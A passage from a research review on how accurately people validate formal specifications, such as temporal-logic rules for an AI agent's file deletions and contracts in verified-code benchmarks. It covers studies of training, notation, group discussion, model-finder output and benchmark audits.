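- If the agent does not delete the file, it needs no approval.
- If the agent has approval, it may delete the file.
- If the agent has no approval, it must not delete the file.

Someone who knows these four rules gets all four inferences right without studying logic. The first and last rules correspond to modus ponens and modus tollens, and the middle two prevent the fallacies. A similar schema covers obligations, such as "if a customer asks, the agent must erase the file". In the 1986 experiments, a short lesson about obligations improved performance on the selection task, but the logic course did not.

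Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett's *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* similarly found that graduate students of law, medicine and psychology improved at problems about conditionals, while chemistry students did not. Law students spend much of their time studying what people may and must do.

A lesson about permissions teaches what an approval rule ought to mean, so it could encourage reviewers to misread G(delete → F approve) as requiring approval before deletion. The company would still have to teach reviewers what F means.

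### How long the gains last

Some short lessons have lasting effects. Nisbett describes sessions of less than an hour that taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. The effects lasted at least several weeks, and people who had learned from concrete examples also applied the principle to very different problems. In another study, researchers taught students to ignore money they could not get back, then phoned them two weeks later, pretending to conduct an opinion poll. The trained students still used the rule more than untrained students.

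Nisbett thinks statistics is easier to teach than logic because people already have a rough sense of it that teachers can improve. He considers the less intuitive implications of the conditional "highly artificial". If he is right, reviewers may forget lessons about vacuous truth sooner than lessons about sampling.

Explaining the answer to a problem can also make people more accurate on similar ones. Boissin, De Neys and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the puzzle of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After a short explanation, most participants solved such puzzles correctly, even when they had to answer quickly, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these puzzles all contain the same trap, whereas a reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the next formula has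 a missing G, a misplaced bracket or no fault.

Practice with examples and faults is closer to a reviewer's work. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2025) reports an experiment in which 155 undergraduates worked on logic problems. Those who repaired faulty examples or filled in missing steps did better on a later test than those who received passive examples. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* reports that teaching adults more examples improved their conditional reasoning about algebra. Similarly, a reviewer who knows many ways for a deletion to go wrong might more easily think of one that a formula allows, but neither study tested this on specifications.

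### Making reviewers show their work

Hurley and colleagues adopted a classroom method called active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading or hearing it. An analysis of 225 studies of science, technology and mathematics courses had found that active learning raised performance and reduced failure rates.

Their 55 participants came mostly from the same kind of volunteer pool as those in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment. After videos, a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged ten STL specifications on the grid game, deciding whether every path a specification allowed would win. Four people thought aloud while they worked, and Hurley and colleagues analyzed their results separately. The other 51 worked under one of three conditions:

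- The control group only judged the specifications.
- A second group also had to draw paths that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid".
- A third group had the same task, but software rejected any path that broke the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

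| | Control | Paths, no feedback | Paths with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Excluded for giving up on the experiment | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.453). The groups that drew paths took about twice as long and scored four or five percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drawing paths also did not significantly improve how well participants' confidence predicted whether they were right.

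Hurley and colleagues asked for paths that satisfied the specification, and such paths always existed, but without feedback 34% of the paths broke it. Some missed a time limit by one step, others ignored part of the formula, and some were too short to be meaningful. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%.

Feedback did make the work less unpleasant. Of the 14 people who described the task as confusing or frustrating, eight had drawn paths without feedback and only one with it. But the feedback didn't tell participants whether their verdicts were right, so they could learn that a path satisfied the formula without learning that the specification was flawed.

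### Why winning examples can mislead

Three winning paths show that a specification allows the agent to win, but not that it prevents the agent from losing. If 5% of the allowed paths end in a loss, three random paths would all be wins 86% of the time (0.95³), and a reviewer would need to check 59 random paths for a 95% chance of seeing a loss. Participants who wanted to answer "valid" did not choose paths at random, because they needed winning ones and could steer toward the objective.

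Hurley and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On invalid specifications, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the formula. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but still approved it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may have focused participants' attention on a small part of what the specification allowed.

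On valid specifications, paths that satisfied the specification were instead correlated with right answers. This is weak evidence that drawing correct paths helps people judge, because the rules of the task partly guarantee the correlation. Someone who wrongly calls a valid specification invalid has to give a losing path as proof, and every losing path violates a valid specification.

By the same logic, the software should have prevented most wrong rejections in the group with feedback. If it accepted only paths that satisfied the specification and required a losing path for an answer of "invalid", participants could not reject a valid specification without giving up on the question, which happened on only eight of 160 questions. Nearly all of the group's errors would then be false acceptances. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that a specification's validity made no significant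 difference to accuracy. The software may have checked whether a path satisfied the specification without requiring the path's result to match the answer.

### What the experiment could have missed

After the exclusions, each group had only 13 to 15 people. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of drawing paths with feedback runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of about 16 points, but only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a benefit of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point benefit reliably would take about 140 people per group.

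The exclusions may also have hidden a benefit. After the experiment, Hurley and colleagues excluded participants they judged to have given up, based on time spent and, in the groups that drew paths, on how participants had worked. This removed 24% of the control group but only 6% of the group with feedback. If people who gave up would have scored badly, excluding them raised the control group's average the most.

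Even the largest plausible benefit from training would leave the company accepting too many flawed specifications. If 20% of its specifications are flawed and reviewers are equally accurate on flawed and good ones, about 13% of the specifications they accept will be flawed at the control group's accuracy of 62%. That share falls to 11% at 67% accuracy and to just under 7% at 78%, the largest plausible gain of 16 points.

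Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lasted a single session, whereas much of the research that found strong effects of active learning covered a semester or more. Many participants were complete novices, and only seven rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. In the control group, people with more experience in science and engineering tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.60, not significant after correction for multiple tests), and this pattern was weaker in the other groups. Drawing paths might therefore help people with little technical background, but the control group had too few of them to tell. The results are evidence against brief training as a solution for novices, but much weaker evidence about the effect of months of practice on engineers.

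### A tutor for temporal logic

The LTL Tutor, a free website by Prasad and colleagues, is designed for repeated practice. It assumes that users have already had some introduction to logic, and it targets the misconceptions in the LTL catalog. One kind of question gives a requirement in English and several formulas to choose from. For "whenever the agent deletes a file, it reports this then or later", the choices might be:

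| Formula | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| G(delete → F notify) | The user understands the formula |
| delete → F notify | The user assumes an "always" that isn't there |
| G(delete → notify) | The user assumes an "eventually" that isn't there |
| F(delete → F notify) | The user confuses "always" with "eventually" |

The software creates each wrong formula by applying a rule for a particular misconception to the correct one. When a user chooses a wrong formula, the software shows an example trace and how that formula relates to the correct one. Other questions ask whether a trace satisfies a formula, and users can step through the trace to see which parts of the formula hold in each state. The software estimates which misconceptions a user is likely to have, giving recent mistakes more weight, and adjusts later questions based on that estimate. After five wrong answers, it describes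 the user's most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Each person averaged about nine answers and two mistakes, so many users probably never reached the explanation of their misconception. The error rate doesn't measure how much users learned, and Prasad and colleagues' paper on the tutor does not report a learning gain.

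In a 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues asked whether the tutor's users improve. Their statistical model relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a person has answered, while allowing for differences between students and between formulas. It has to allow for difficulty because the tutor chooses questions that target a user's weaknesses, which could hide improvement. But a rising score would show only that people get better at the tutor's own questions. Without a comparison group, it also couldn't separate the tutor's effect from that of a course taken at the same time.

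Lu and Krishnamurthi (2024), in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, applied the same idea in a related tutor on what programs do. They tested it in several settings and concluded that it "appears to improve understanding".

### Better exercises and better reviews

Someone could do well on the LTL Tutor's exercises and still be a poor reviewer. The tutor lets users compare several formulas, one of which is correct, but a reviewer often has a single formula and has to imagine what a better one would contain. Reviewers also have to start by reading the formula, and the tutor doesn't ask users to explain formulas in English, partly because software can't reliably grade the explanations and partly because people had done fairly well at this in earlier studies.

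Evaluations of computer tutors in other subjects have generally found gains, but their size depended heavily on whether the test matched the lessons. After a lecture, beginners in Greenman and colleagues' study described LTL formulas somewhat better but wrote them hardly any better, which hints at a similar limit for LTL. The groups were so small, however, that even the larger difference may be due to chance.

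Some newer tools have even less evidence to support them. *LogicLearner* (2025) describes software for practicing logic proofs and reports that students in a large university course became much more confident after lessons and practice with it. This rise in confidence is no evidence of better review, because the programmers who judged AI-written assertions were about as confident when wrong as when right.

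*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser game in which a wizard can cast a spell only if a temporal formula is true of the trace so far. Players change the trace to make their own formulas true and their enemies' formulas false. Making formulas false is good practice for a reviewer, who also has to look for ways to break a rule. However, Bisping and colleagues intend the game as a first introduction to logic, lasting 30 to 60 minutes or more, and leave "until" out of its spells. They describe the game's design but don't measure what players learn.

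In a convincing test of any of these tools, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to training and, weeks later, ask them to judge new specifications, some of them flawed. They would count false acceptances and false rejections separately. Without separate counts, training that only made reviewers more suspicious could appear to make them more accurate, because they would catch more flawed specifications while also rejecting more good ones.

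Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for edge cases, where a system obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. One participant came up with this approach independently, imagining that the robot *wanted* an opponent to catch it and checking whether the specification would prevent that. A reviewer of the deletion rule could imagine an agent that wants to destroy the payroll records and look for a way to do it without breaking the rule. Hurley and colleagues also propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs already involve looking for such cases.

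## Whether a different notation or review task helps

The file company could also keep the same reviewers but write the rules in a more readable notation, choose more familiar words, have the reviewers discuss each rule, or give them software that generates examples. Researchers have tried most of these ideas, but seldom on validation. One exception is the capture-the-flag experiment, in which Siu and colleagues found that English text and decision trees worked no better than raw formulas.

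### Patterns in place of operators

Many temporal requirements take one of a few standard forms. Property specification patterns, which Matthew Dwyer and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s, give each form a short phrase. "Delete leads-to notify" means that a notification follows every deletion, and "approve precedes delete" means that no deletion happens before an approval. Software translates these phrases into a logic such as LTL. "Approve precedes delete" becomes (¬delete) W approve, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between the operators U and W.

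Event Processing Language (EPL) is a query language for monitoring streams of events. An EPL rule has an initial status and a list of events that change it. In simplified notation, the same deletion rule is:

- At the start: satisfied so far
- Approval: permanently satisfied
- Deletion with no earlier approval: permanently violated

In all three versions, one approval covers every later deletion. This fault is easiest to see in EPL, where the first approval permanently satisfies the rule. "Approve precedes delete" is more misleading because it sounds as if each deletion needs its own approval.

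Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), property specification patterns, and Event Processing Language (EPL). They ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, each of whom used one notation. Participants saw a specification and a trace, and decided whether a given status, such as "permanently violated", was correct. They understood patterns best, then EPL, then LTL, with statistically significant differences. More advanced participants did about as well as novices.

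This is good evidence that notation affects how well people read temporal rules. It doesn't contradict the capture-the-flag result, because the tasks were different. Someone could give the right status for every trace they see and still not think of the trace in which the agent deletes the payroll records after an approval for a draft. Patterns may also simplify the rules more than the English version in the capture-the-flag game did, since a single phrase replaces a combination of operators.

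*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports a separate experiment on writing specifications. The researchers randomly assigned 215 computer science students to one of the three notations. The students received training material a week in advance and could use it during the test, in which they formalized five sets of rules about bank loans, hospital treatment and renovation work in buildings with lead paint. Three experts graded how much of each requirement's meaning the students had captured.

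| Average score for meaning | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students (145) | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students (62) | 31% | 50% | 47% |

The table leaves out eight students whose data Czepa and colleagues considered unreliable. Patterns were clearly better than LTL at both levels, but even the students who used them captured only about half of the meaning. Among master's students, the small difference between patterns and EPL was not significant.

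The students' own judgments barely reflected the differences between notations. Master's students agreed that the formalization was correct in 46% of responses in the LTL group, 51% in the pattern group and 44% in the EPL group.

In one example, Czepa and colleagues formalize the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened as (¬activity 2) U activity 1, and call the formula semantically correct. A reviewer should reject it, because U requires activity 1 to happen eventually and the English rule does not. The engineer's second attempt at the deletion rule makes the same mistake. If the graders accepted such formulas from students, the scores for LTL are too high and the advantage of patterns is larger than it appears.

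### English sentences with a formal meaning

Some pattern languages use whole sentences, such as "It is always the case that if R holds, then S previously held." Anyone can read such a sentence, but their interpretation may differ from its formal meaning. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested this with a language called HanforPL in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*. They recruited participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, through their own contacts and a car manufacturer.

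Participants saw 17 sentence patterns, each with four diagrams showing when R and S were true, and decided whether each diagram satisfied the sentence. The 26 people with no training in HanforPL got 75% of the 68 questions right, and the ten with some training got 79%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant.

Henkel and colleagues consider these results favorable because they deliberately chose many difficult cases. For "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of answers were correct, but other phrases led to many more wrong answers.

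| Phrase | What many participants got wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold without R | 64% |
| "R holds after at most d seconds" | R has to keep holding from then on | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may hold at the same time as R | 47% |
| "then S holds afterwards" | S has to hold immediately | 42–53% |
| "once R becomes satisfied" | The rule ignores an R that is true from the start | 11–17% |

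The last phrase could lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous rule. Suppose the company writes, "Once a file becomes locked, deletion stays blocked for at least an hour." If the file is already locked when the session begins, it never *becomes* locked, so the rule doesn't protect it. Most participants treated an R that was true at the start as if it had just become true, so they would presumably think the file was safe. Even those trained in formal logic gave the right answer only 13% to 20% of the time.

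HanforPL also gave the same words two meanings. "The backup is complete after at most 60 seconds" means the backup has to stay complete, but "if a request arrives, the backup is complete after at most 60 seconds" means it has to be complete only briefly. Henkel and colleagues noticed this oversight while preparing the survey and left it in to see which meaning people assumed. About 90% of answers on the conditional version were correct, so they propose adding "persistently" to the unconditional one. They warn that too many such words would make the sentences hard to read.

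Accuracy correlated strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65) but not significantly with experience in requirements engineering (0.23). Knowing logic therefore still helps when people read English sentences. The study had no LTL group, so it can't show whether these engineers would have done better or worse with formulas. It also tested judgments about single traces, not validation.

### Clearer style in the same notation

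A company that has to keep its notation can still write more clearly in it. In a second questionnaire, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer asked their students to compare ways of writing the same thing in Z. Most students preferred conditionals in their natural order ("if i comes before j, the value at i is smaller than the value at j") to reversed versions with the same meaning. They also preferred standard mathematical operators to longer definitions. The students disagreed about whether to name every important concept. Some found the named version easier to follow, while others found the compact version less intimidating.

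In a validation task, also part of the questionnaire, students read a description in English and a specification in Z and decided whether the specification represented the description correctly. But Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer used these answers to decide whose preferences to count, and did not report how often the students were right. Preferences alone are weak evidence, since the capture-the-flag participants tended to prefer English but did no better with it.

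Reading times are hard to interpret too. For three versions of one specification, the median reading time fell from 34 seconds to 18.5 and then 14.5. The students already knew the problem when they reached the later versions, so practice may explain the drop.

### Familiar situations and familiar words

Psychologists' best-known remedy for errors with conditionals is to make the rule realistic. Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students in Florida a selection task about the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Of 40 students, 29 chose the correct cards, whereas none did with an abstract rule. A realistic rule about postage did not help, apparently because the students had no experience with one. Griggs and Cox suggested that participants succeed by remembering real violations, not by reasoning better.

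Cheng and Holyoak (1985) found that people who had never come across the postage rule did much better when they learned the reason for it, so experience was not essential. Even with an abstract permission rule, which said that taking action A required first satisfying precondition P, 61% of answers were correct, compared with 19% for an ordinary abstract rule. These results fit Ragni and colleagues' later finding that people do much better with rules of conduct.

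The company could therefore tell reviewers that a formula is supposed to express a permission, and explain its purpose. However, participants in the drinking-age task look for people who break a rule they assume is right, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether the rule itself is right. If the formula resembles a familiar rule, the reviewer may check the familiar rule instead of the one the engineer wrote.

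Familiar words don't always help. On many of Vinter and colleagues' tasks in Z, the group given abstract material did better. A word like *approve* suggests that a person looked at the file before the agent deleted it, but the formula (¬delete) W approve doesn't specify who approved or which file they approved.

In *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, Danas (2016) tested different wordings of one specification on online workers. The specification described an address book in which an entry could lead nowhere. Danas presented it as a catalog's table of contents, a set of linked web pages or a postal system. Participants then chose one of four repairs. Averaged over four kinds of example, about 50% chose correctly with the catalog, 30% with the web pages and 56% with the postal system. Danas suggests that a missing post office seems more alarming than the same fault in the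 other settings.

The groups were small, but the difference between the web pages and the postal system is probably too large to be due to chance. The logic was the same in all three versions, so the wording affected whether people found the fault. However, this was a debugging task, so participants already knew that something was wrong, whereas a reviewer has to find that out.

### Discussing the rule in a group

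Moshman and Geil (1998) gave an abstract selection task to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the correct cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six that discussed the task.

Each successful group may have had a member who already knew the answer and persuaded the others. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, about 40% of groups this size would include such a person, which is well below 75%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped some groups find an answer that no member would have found alone. But with only 32 people working alone, the true individual rate could be as high as 25%, in which case about three-quarters of the groups would have included someone who could solve the task.

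Unlike the independent reviewers considered earlier, reviewers in a group can change each other's minds. This helps when one of them has a convincing argument. A reviewer who finds a fault usually has one, because they can show the others a trace that satisfies the formula and ask whether the company wants that behavior.

Discussion can't help if nobody finds such a trace. Only 10% of programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognized that the assertion about lists with repeated elements was incorrect. If five such programmers judged it independently, the chance that at least one would notice is 41%. That person could still be outvoted four to one. The company could prevent this by letting a single unwanted trace block approval, however many reviewers like the rule.

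Moshman and Geil's groups worked on a puzzle, and the specification experiments described so far tested individuals. Group discussion is a promising remedy, but it still needs to be tested on validation. Some groups in such a test should review correct specifications, because discussion might also persuade people to reject them.

### Counterexamples from software

A model finder is software that searches for a situation that satisfies a set of logical statements. It can generate examples of what a specification allows. If someone also states a property that should follow from the specification, the model finder can look for a counterexample, meaning a situation that satisfies the specification but violates the property.

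Many researchers have proposed showing *minimal* counterexamples, which contain no unnecessary facts. Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* with students in a logic course who used Alloy. The students had specified a method for freeing computer memory that fails when pieces of memory refer to each other in a cycle. They had to add a condition that ruled out all cycles. One group saw minimal counterexamples, and the other saw maximal ones, which contain as many facts as possible.

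| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to ordinary Alloy output | 28 | 10 |
| Ruled out all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only pieces that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Made an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

So many students gave up on the special output that the success rates can't show which kind of output is better. But the incomplete repairs show how a small example can mislead. The smallest cycle is a piece of memory that refers to itself, and students who saw only this case sometimes fixed nothing else. An engineer could make the same mistake with the deletion rule after seeing only its smallest violation, one deletion with no approval. The formula (¬delete) W approve rules that out but still allows the agent to delete two files after approval for one.

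Minimal counterexamples helped in one of Danas's experiments. Online workers looking for the faulty part of a grade book specification needed 2.5 attempts on average with minimal counterexamples and 3.6 with ordinary ones. For an address book specification, the averages were 4.2 and 4.4, which is not a significant difference.

Software can also highlight the rules responsible for a result. An unsatisfiable core is a set of rules that together make something impossible. Provenance identifies the rules that explain a fact in one example. Danas and colleagues compared the two methods using a specification for a cats' club that accidentally excluded the cat at its center.

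Among students, 79% of those who saw a core chose the right repair, compared with 66% of those who saw provenance, though this difference could be due to chance. Six of the 35 students who saw provenance chose a repair that damaged another part of the specification by changing which cats count as connected. None of the 28 who saw a core chose that repair, but one chose a different harmful one. Danas and colleagues suspect that the additional rule in the core made students think about the specification as a whole.

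Online workers, who read English translations of simpler specifications, did better with provenance than with a core. Those who saw provenance identified the responsible rule 54% of the time for the address book and 73% for the grade book, compared with 18% and 43% for those who saw a core. For the address book, provenance highlighted a single rule, but 46% of the participants who saw it still blamed another one.

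All these experiments are about debugging. To produce a counterexample, the software needs a property that the specification should satisfy, and in validation the reviewer may not have one. If the company had already written down exactly what it wants, it could use that as the specification. A partial property can still be useful. "The agent never deletes payroll records without finance's approval" doesn't cover everything the company wants, but a model finder could use it to expose the fault in the deletion rule.

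### Examples of what a rule allows and forbids

Software can show reviewers what a specification allows even when they have no property to check. Most model finders show one allowed example at a time. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to show several at once or to include examples that violate the specification.

The participants looked at pictures and tried to work out the rules behind them, without ever seeing a specification. In one case, the pictures showed imaginary creatures that ate and sang to each other, and one of the hidden rules was that exactly two creatures are always eating. Participants then judged new pictures and statements about the rules.

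Showing several allowed examples together had no clear effect. Including forbidden examples helped somewhat with all three sets of rules. When participants thought aloud, they guessed which rule a forbidden example broke, then checked that no allowed example broke the same rule. This worked less well for a more complicated set of rules because there were too many possible guesses. Carefully chosen pairs of allowed and forbidden examples helped participants decide what to test.

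A review tool could show similar pairs for (¬delete) W approve:

| Trace | Result |
|---|---|
| Approve the draft, delete the draft, delete the payroll records | Allowed |
| Delete the draft, approve the draft, delete the payroll records | Forbidden |

The traces contain the same three events and differ only in the order of the first two. A reviewer who compares them can see that the rule restricts deletions only until the first approval, and that the payroll records never need their own approval.

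Generated examples can include a case the reviewer did not think of, unlike the paths that Hurley and colleagues' participants drew themselves. But the software has to choose the examples well, because a random trace that the specification allows may contain one approval and one deletion, which would only reassure the reviewer. Dyer and colleagues' results are about learning hidden rules, so they don't show that generated examples reduce false acceptances when people can see the specification.

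### Warnings that a rule never applied

A vacuity warning alerts the reviewer that a trace satisfied a conditional only because its if-part never came true. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) describes software whose explanations can show this. In the paper's example, a delivery robot must charge immediately after its battery runs low, and one trace satisfies the rule because the battery never runs low.

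The software gives two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the result, whatever else changes. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts that could change the result if they were different. For G(delete → approved) and a trace with no deletions, the absence of a deletion in every state is a sufficient reason. The absence of a deletion in any one state where *approved* is false is a contrastive explanation, because adding a deletion there would break the rule.

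A reviewer who sees this explanation would know that the trace never tested the approval step. However, a sufficient reason can also conceal the problem. Suppose a person approves the deletion of a file before the session starts, but the agent never deletes it. In every state, the rule holds for either of two reasons, because there is no deletion or because *approved* is true. "The file had approval throughout" is therefore also a sufficient reason, but it doesn't show that the agent deleted nothing. With two options in each state, a trace of ten such states has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal reasons. A tool that showed only one of them would need to favor those that mention missing deletions.

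The explanations can also be long. In a session with 1,000 states and no deletions, a sufficient reason for this rule contains 1,000 separate facts. A reviewer would need a summary, such as "no deletions occurred".

Fionda and colleagues evaluate their software on real-world event logs. This shows that the software can compute explanations, but not whether the explanations help people judge specifications. Vacuity warnings also catch only one kind of problem. They would not reveal the fault in (¬delete) W approve when the agent does delete files, and an agent with nothing to delete would trigger a warning even if the rule is correct.

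### Comparing several specifications

The company could also ask reviewers which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a single one is. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment with access-control policies, fewer than half of the participants chose correctly without further help. But the experiment doesn't show whether choosing is more reliable than judging one specification at a time. The proposal is still untested for temporal specifications like those in the capture-the-flag game.

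Comparing two candidate formulas is appealing mainly because software can find a trace on which they disagree. For (¬delete) U approve and (¬delete) W approve, every such trace contains neither a deletion nor an approval. A reviewer who doesn't know the difference between U and W can still choose between the formulas by deciding whether it is acceptable for the agent never to delete anything if nobody ever approves a deletion.

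The answer leads to the better formula, but that formula is still wrong. Both candidates let one approval cover every later deletion, so no trace that separates them can reveal that fault. The company would have to include a candidate that requires a separate approval for each file. Someone would need to have thought of the problem already, or software would need to generate candidates different enough to expose it.

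## Expert and machine checks of specifications for AI-written code

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online workers or programmers with little practice in formal specification. Some evidence about specialists comes from benchmarks for verified code, which test whether AI can write a program and prove it correct. Specialists wrote or approved the specification for each problem. In 2026, several teams rechecked such specifications, mostly with software, and found many faults that the specialists had missed.

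### How contracts differ from rules for an agent

The specifications in these benchmarks are contracts. A precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition states what must be true of its output. For a program that finds a number in a sorted list, the precondition requires the list to be in order. The postcondition requires the program to return the number's first and last positions, or −1 twice if the number is not in the list.

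A contract covers a single run from input to output, so it needs no "always" or "until" and no record of earlier approvals. What the contract should require is also clearer, because a programming contest publishes a description with examples and its website accepts or rejects programs. Anyone with a correct program can also compute the right output for any input. The file company, however, has yet to decide whether approvals lapse, and it has no correct agent to compare with its own.

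Reviewing a contract should therefore be easier than reviewing the deletion rule. But contracts use the same conditionals, negations and quantifiers, and they can also be too permissive or too restrictive.

### Faults that experts approved

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 contest problems with specifications for Rust programs. The team wrote the first 91 by hand, and an AI coding agent drafted the rest. Six experts then reviewed the problems, with at least two working independently on each. They compared the specification with the problem, inspected the proof, and recorded "accept" or "revise" with a written reason. This took about seven minutes per problem.

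The team eventually corrected 132 specifications, or 13%.

| How the fault came to light | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Expert review of the drafts | 45 |
| Software that ran postconditions on wrong outputs | 60 |
| Expert review of postconditions that the software could not run | 13 |
| Expert review of preconditions | 14 |

The software and the extra review of postconditions found 73 that were over-permissive. Both checks came in a later phase, so the experts had apparently already approved all 73. Even if all 45 faults from the first review were over-permissive postconditions, the experts would have caught only 38% of those eventually found.

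One fault was a one-way conditional. The program must return how many burgers of each of two sizes would use up a given number of tomato and cheese slices, or an empty list if no combination works. The specification required that if the result has two entries, a solution exists. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this vacuously, just as an agent that never deletes anything satisfies delete → approved. The reviewers first disagreed about this specification, then changed "if" to "if and only if".

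The two reviewers' verdicts also show how often they noticed the same faults.

| | Preconditions | Postconditions the software could not run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,006 | 152 |
| Reviewers agreed at first | 993 (98.7%) | 131 (86.2%) |
| Faults found | 14 | 13 |
| Faults on which reviewers had disagreed | 13 | 10 |

The reviewers agreed on almost all preconditions because almost all were correct. On 13 of the 14 faulty ones, one of the two experts voted to accept. This suggests that preconditions are not as easy to validate by manual review as Xie and colleagues say.

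Across both columns, 23 of the 27 faulty specifications had been approved by one of the two experts. An individual expert therefore caught at most 57% of the faults on average, and probably fewer, because the 27 don't include any faults that both experts missed. The second expert was clearly worth having, since most of these faults had a good chance of getting past a single reader.

### A benchmark with errors in half of its specifications

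*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems with human-written specifications. The audit used three AI agents built on different models. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's version. If it concluded that they were not equivalent, it had to argue either that a particular one was wrong or that both were reasonable readings of the description.

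The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Most findings came with a concrete counterexample that the team could check, so the full acceptance is less likely to reflect people's tendency to approve things readily.

An earlier team using automated tests had flagged only 18 of the same 161 problems. A benchmark's measured error rate therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly people check it, and the 13% in *VeriContest* may also be too low.

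Some of CLEVER's specifications described the wrong task. For example, one required the smallest prime instead of the largest, and another described decryption instead of encryption. But in more than half of the flawed specifications, the writer expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. In 15 problems the writer used "and" where the meaning required "if … then", and in 12 the writer left out brackets.

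Missing brackets could also ruin a rule for the file company. Suppose the engineer wants logging to be on at all times and every deletion to have approval, and writes

logging ∧ delete → approved.

Lean applies ∧ before →, so `logging ∧ delete → approved` means `(logging ∧ delete) → approved`. An agent that turns logging off can then delete anything without approval. The engineer needed `logging ∧ (delete → approved)`.

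### Estimating the faults that nobody found

These studies count only the faults that someone eventually noticed, but *AuXSpec* contains enough detail to estimate how many nobody noticed. One author, who had experience with Lean, reviewed 300 problems without help from AI and recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file.

The team also used proofs to look for errors. Each problem has two versions of its postcondition, one that states what a correct output is and one that software can run. AI agents tried to prove that the two versions agree on every valid input. If they disagree on any, at least one is wrong.

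| | Proofs revealed the fault | Proofs did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the fault | 3 | 9 |
| Reviewer missed the fault | 2 | ? |

All 14 known faults in this table are in specifications. The earlier count of 22 flawed problems also includes 10 errors in programs, and it seems to leave out the two faults that only the proofs revealed.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the proofs revealed five faults, and the reviewer had found three of them, or 60%. If the reviewer found 60% of all faults, the 12 faults on the reviewer's list imply a total of 20. Since 14 are known, six escaped both checks. The same answer comes from multiplying the two one-sided counts and dividing by the overlap:

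missed by both ≈ (9 × 2) / 3 = 6.

A common correction for small numbers gives 4.5. So about five or six of the 300 specifications, or roughly 2%, may still be wrong after both checks.

This estimate assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that the reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the proofs reveal it. That assumption is doubtful here. The proofs reveal only differences between the two versions of a postcondition. If both versions contain the same misunderstanding, they agree and the proof succeeds, as happened with the nine faults that only the reviewer found.

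For every problem, the agents settled whether the two versions agree, so any remaining fault is probably a misunderstanding that both versions share. A reviewer who compares a specification with its description may be especially good at finding these misunderstandings. If the reviewer found 90% of them, one remains; if the reviewer found 40%, 13 or 14 remain. The 60% figure comes from only five faults and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

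One of the two faults that the reviewer missed was again a matter of brackets. The formula had the form

∀i, i < n → A ↔ B.

The writer meant that A and B are equivalent for every i below n. Lean applies → before ↔, so the formula makes "if i < n then A" equivalent to B, and the postcondition rejected every output. People group the symbols in the way that makes sense to them and may not notice that Lean groups them differently. Showing reviewers the formula with all its brackets might prevent this kind of error.

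### Ratings compared with measured accuracy

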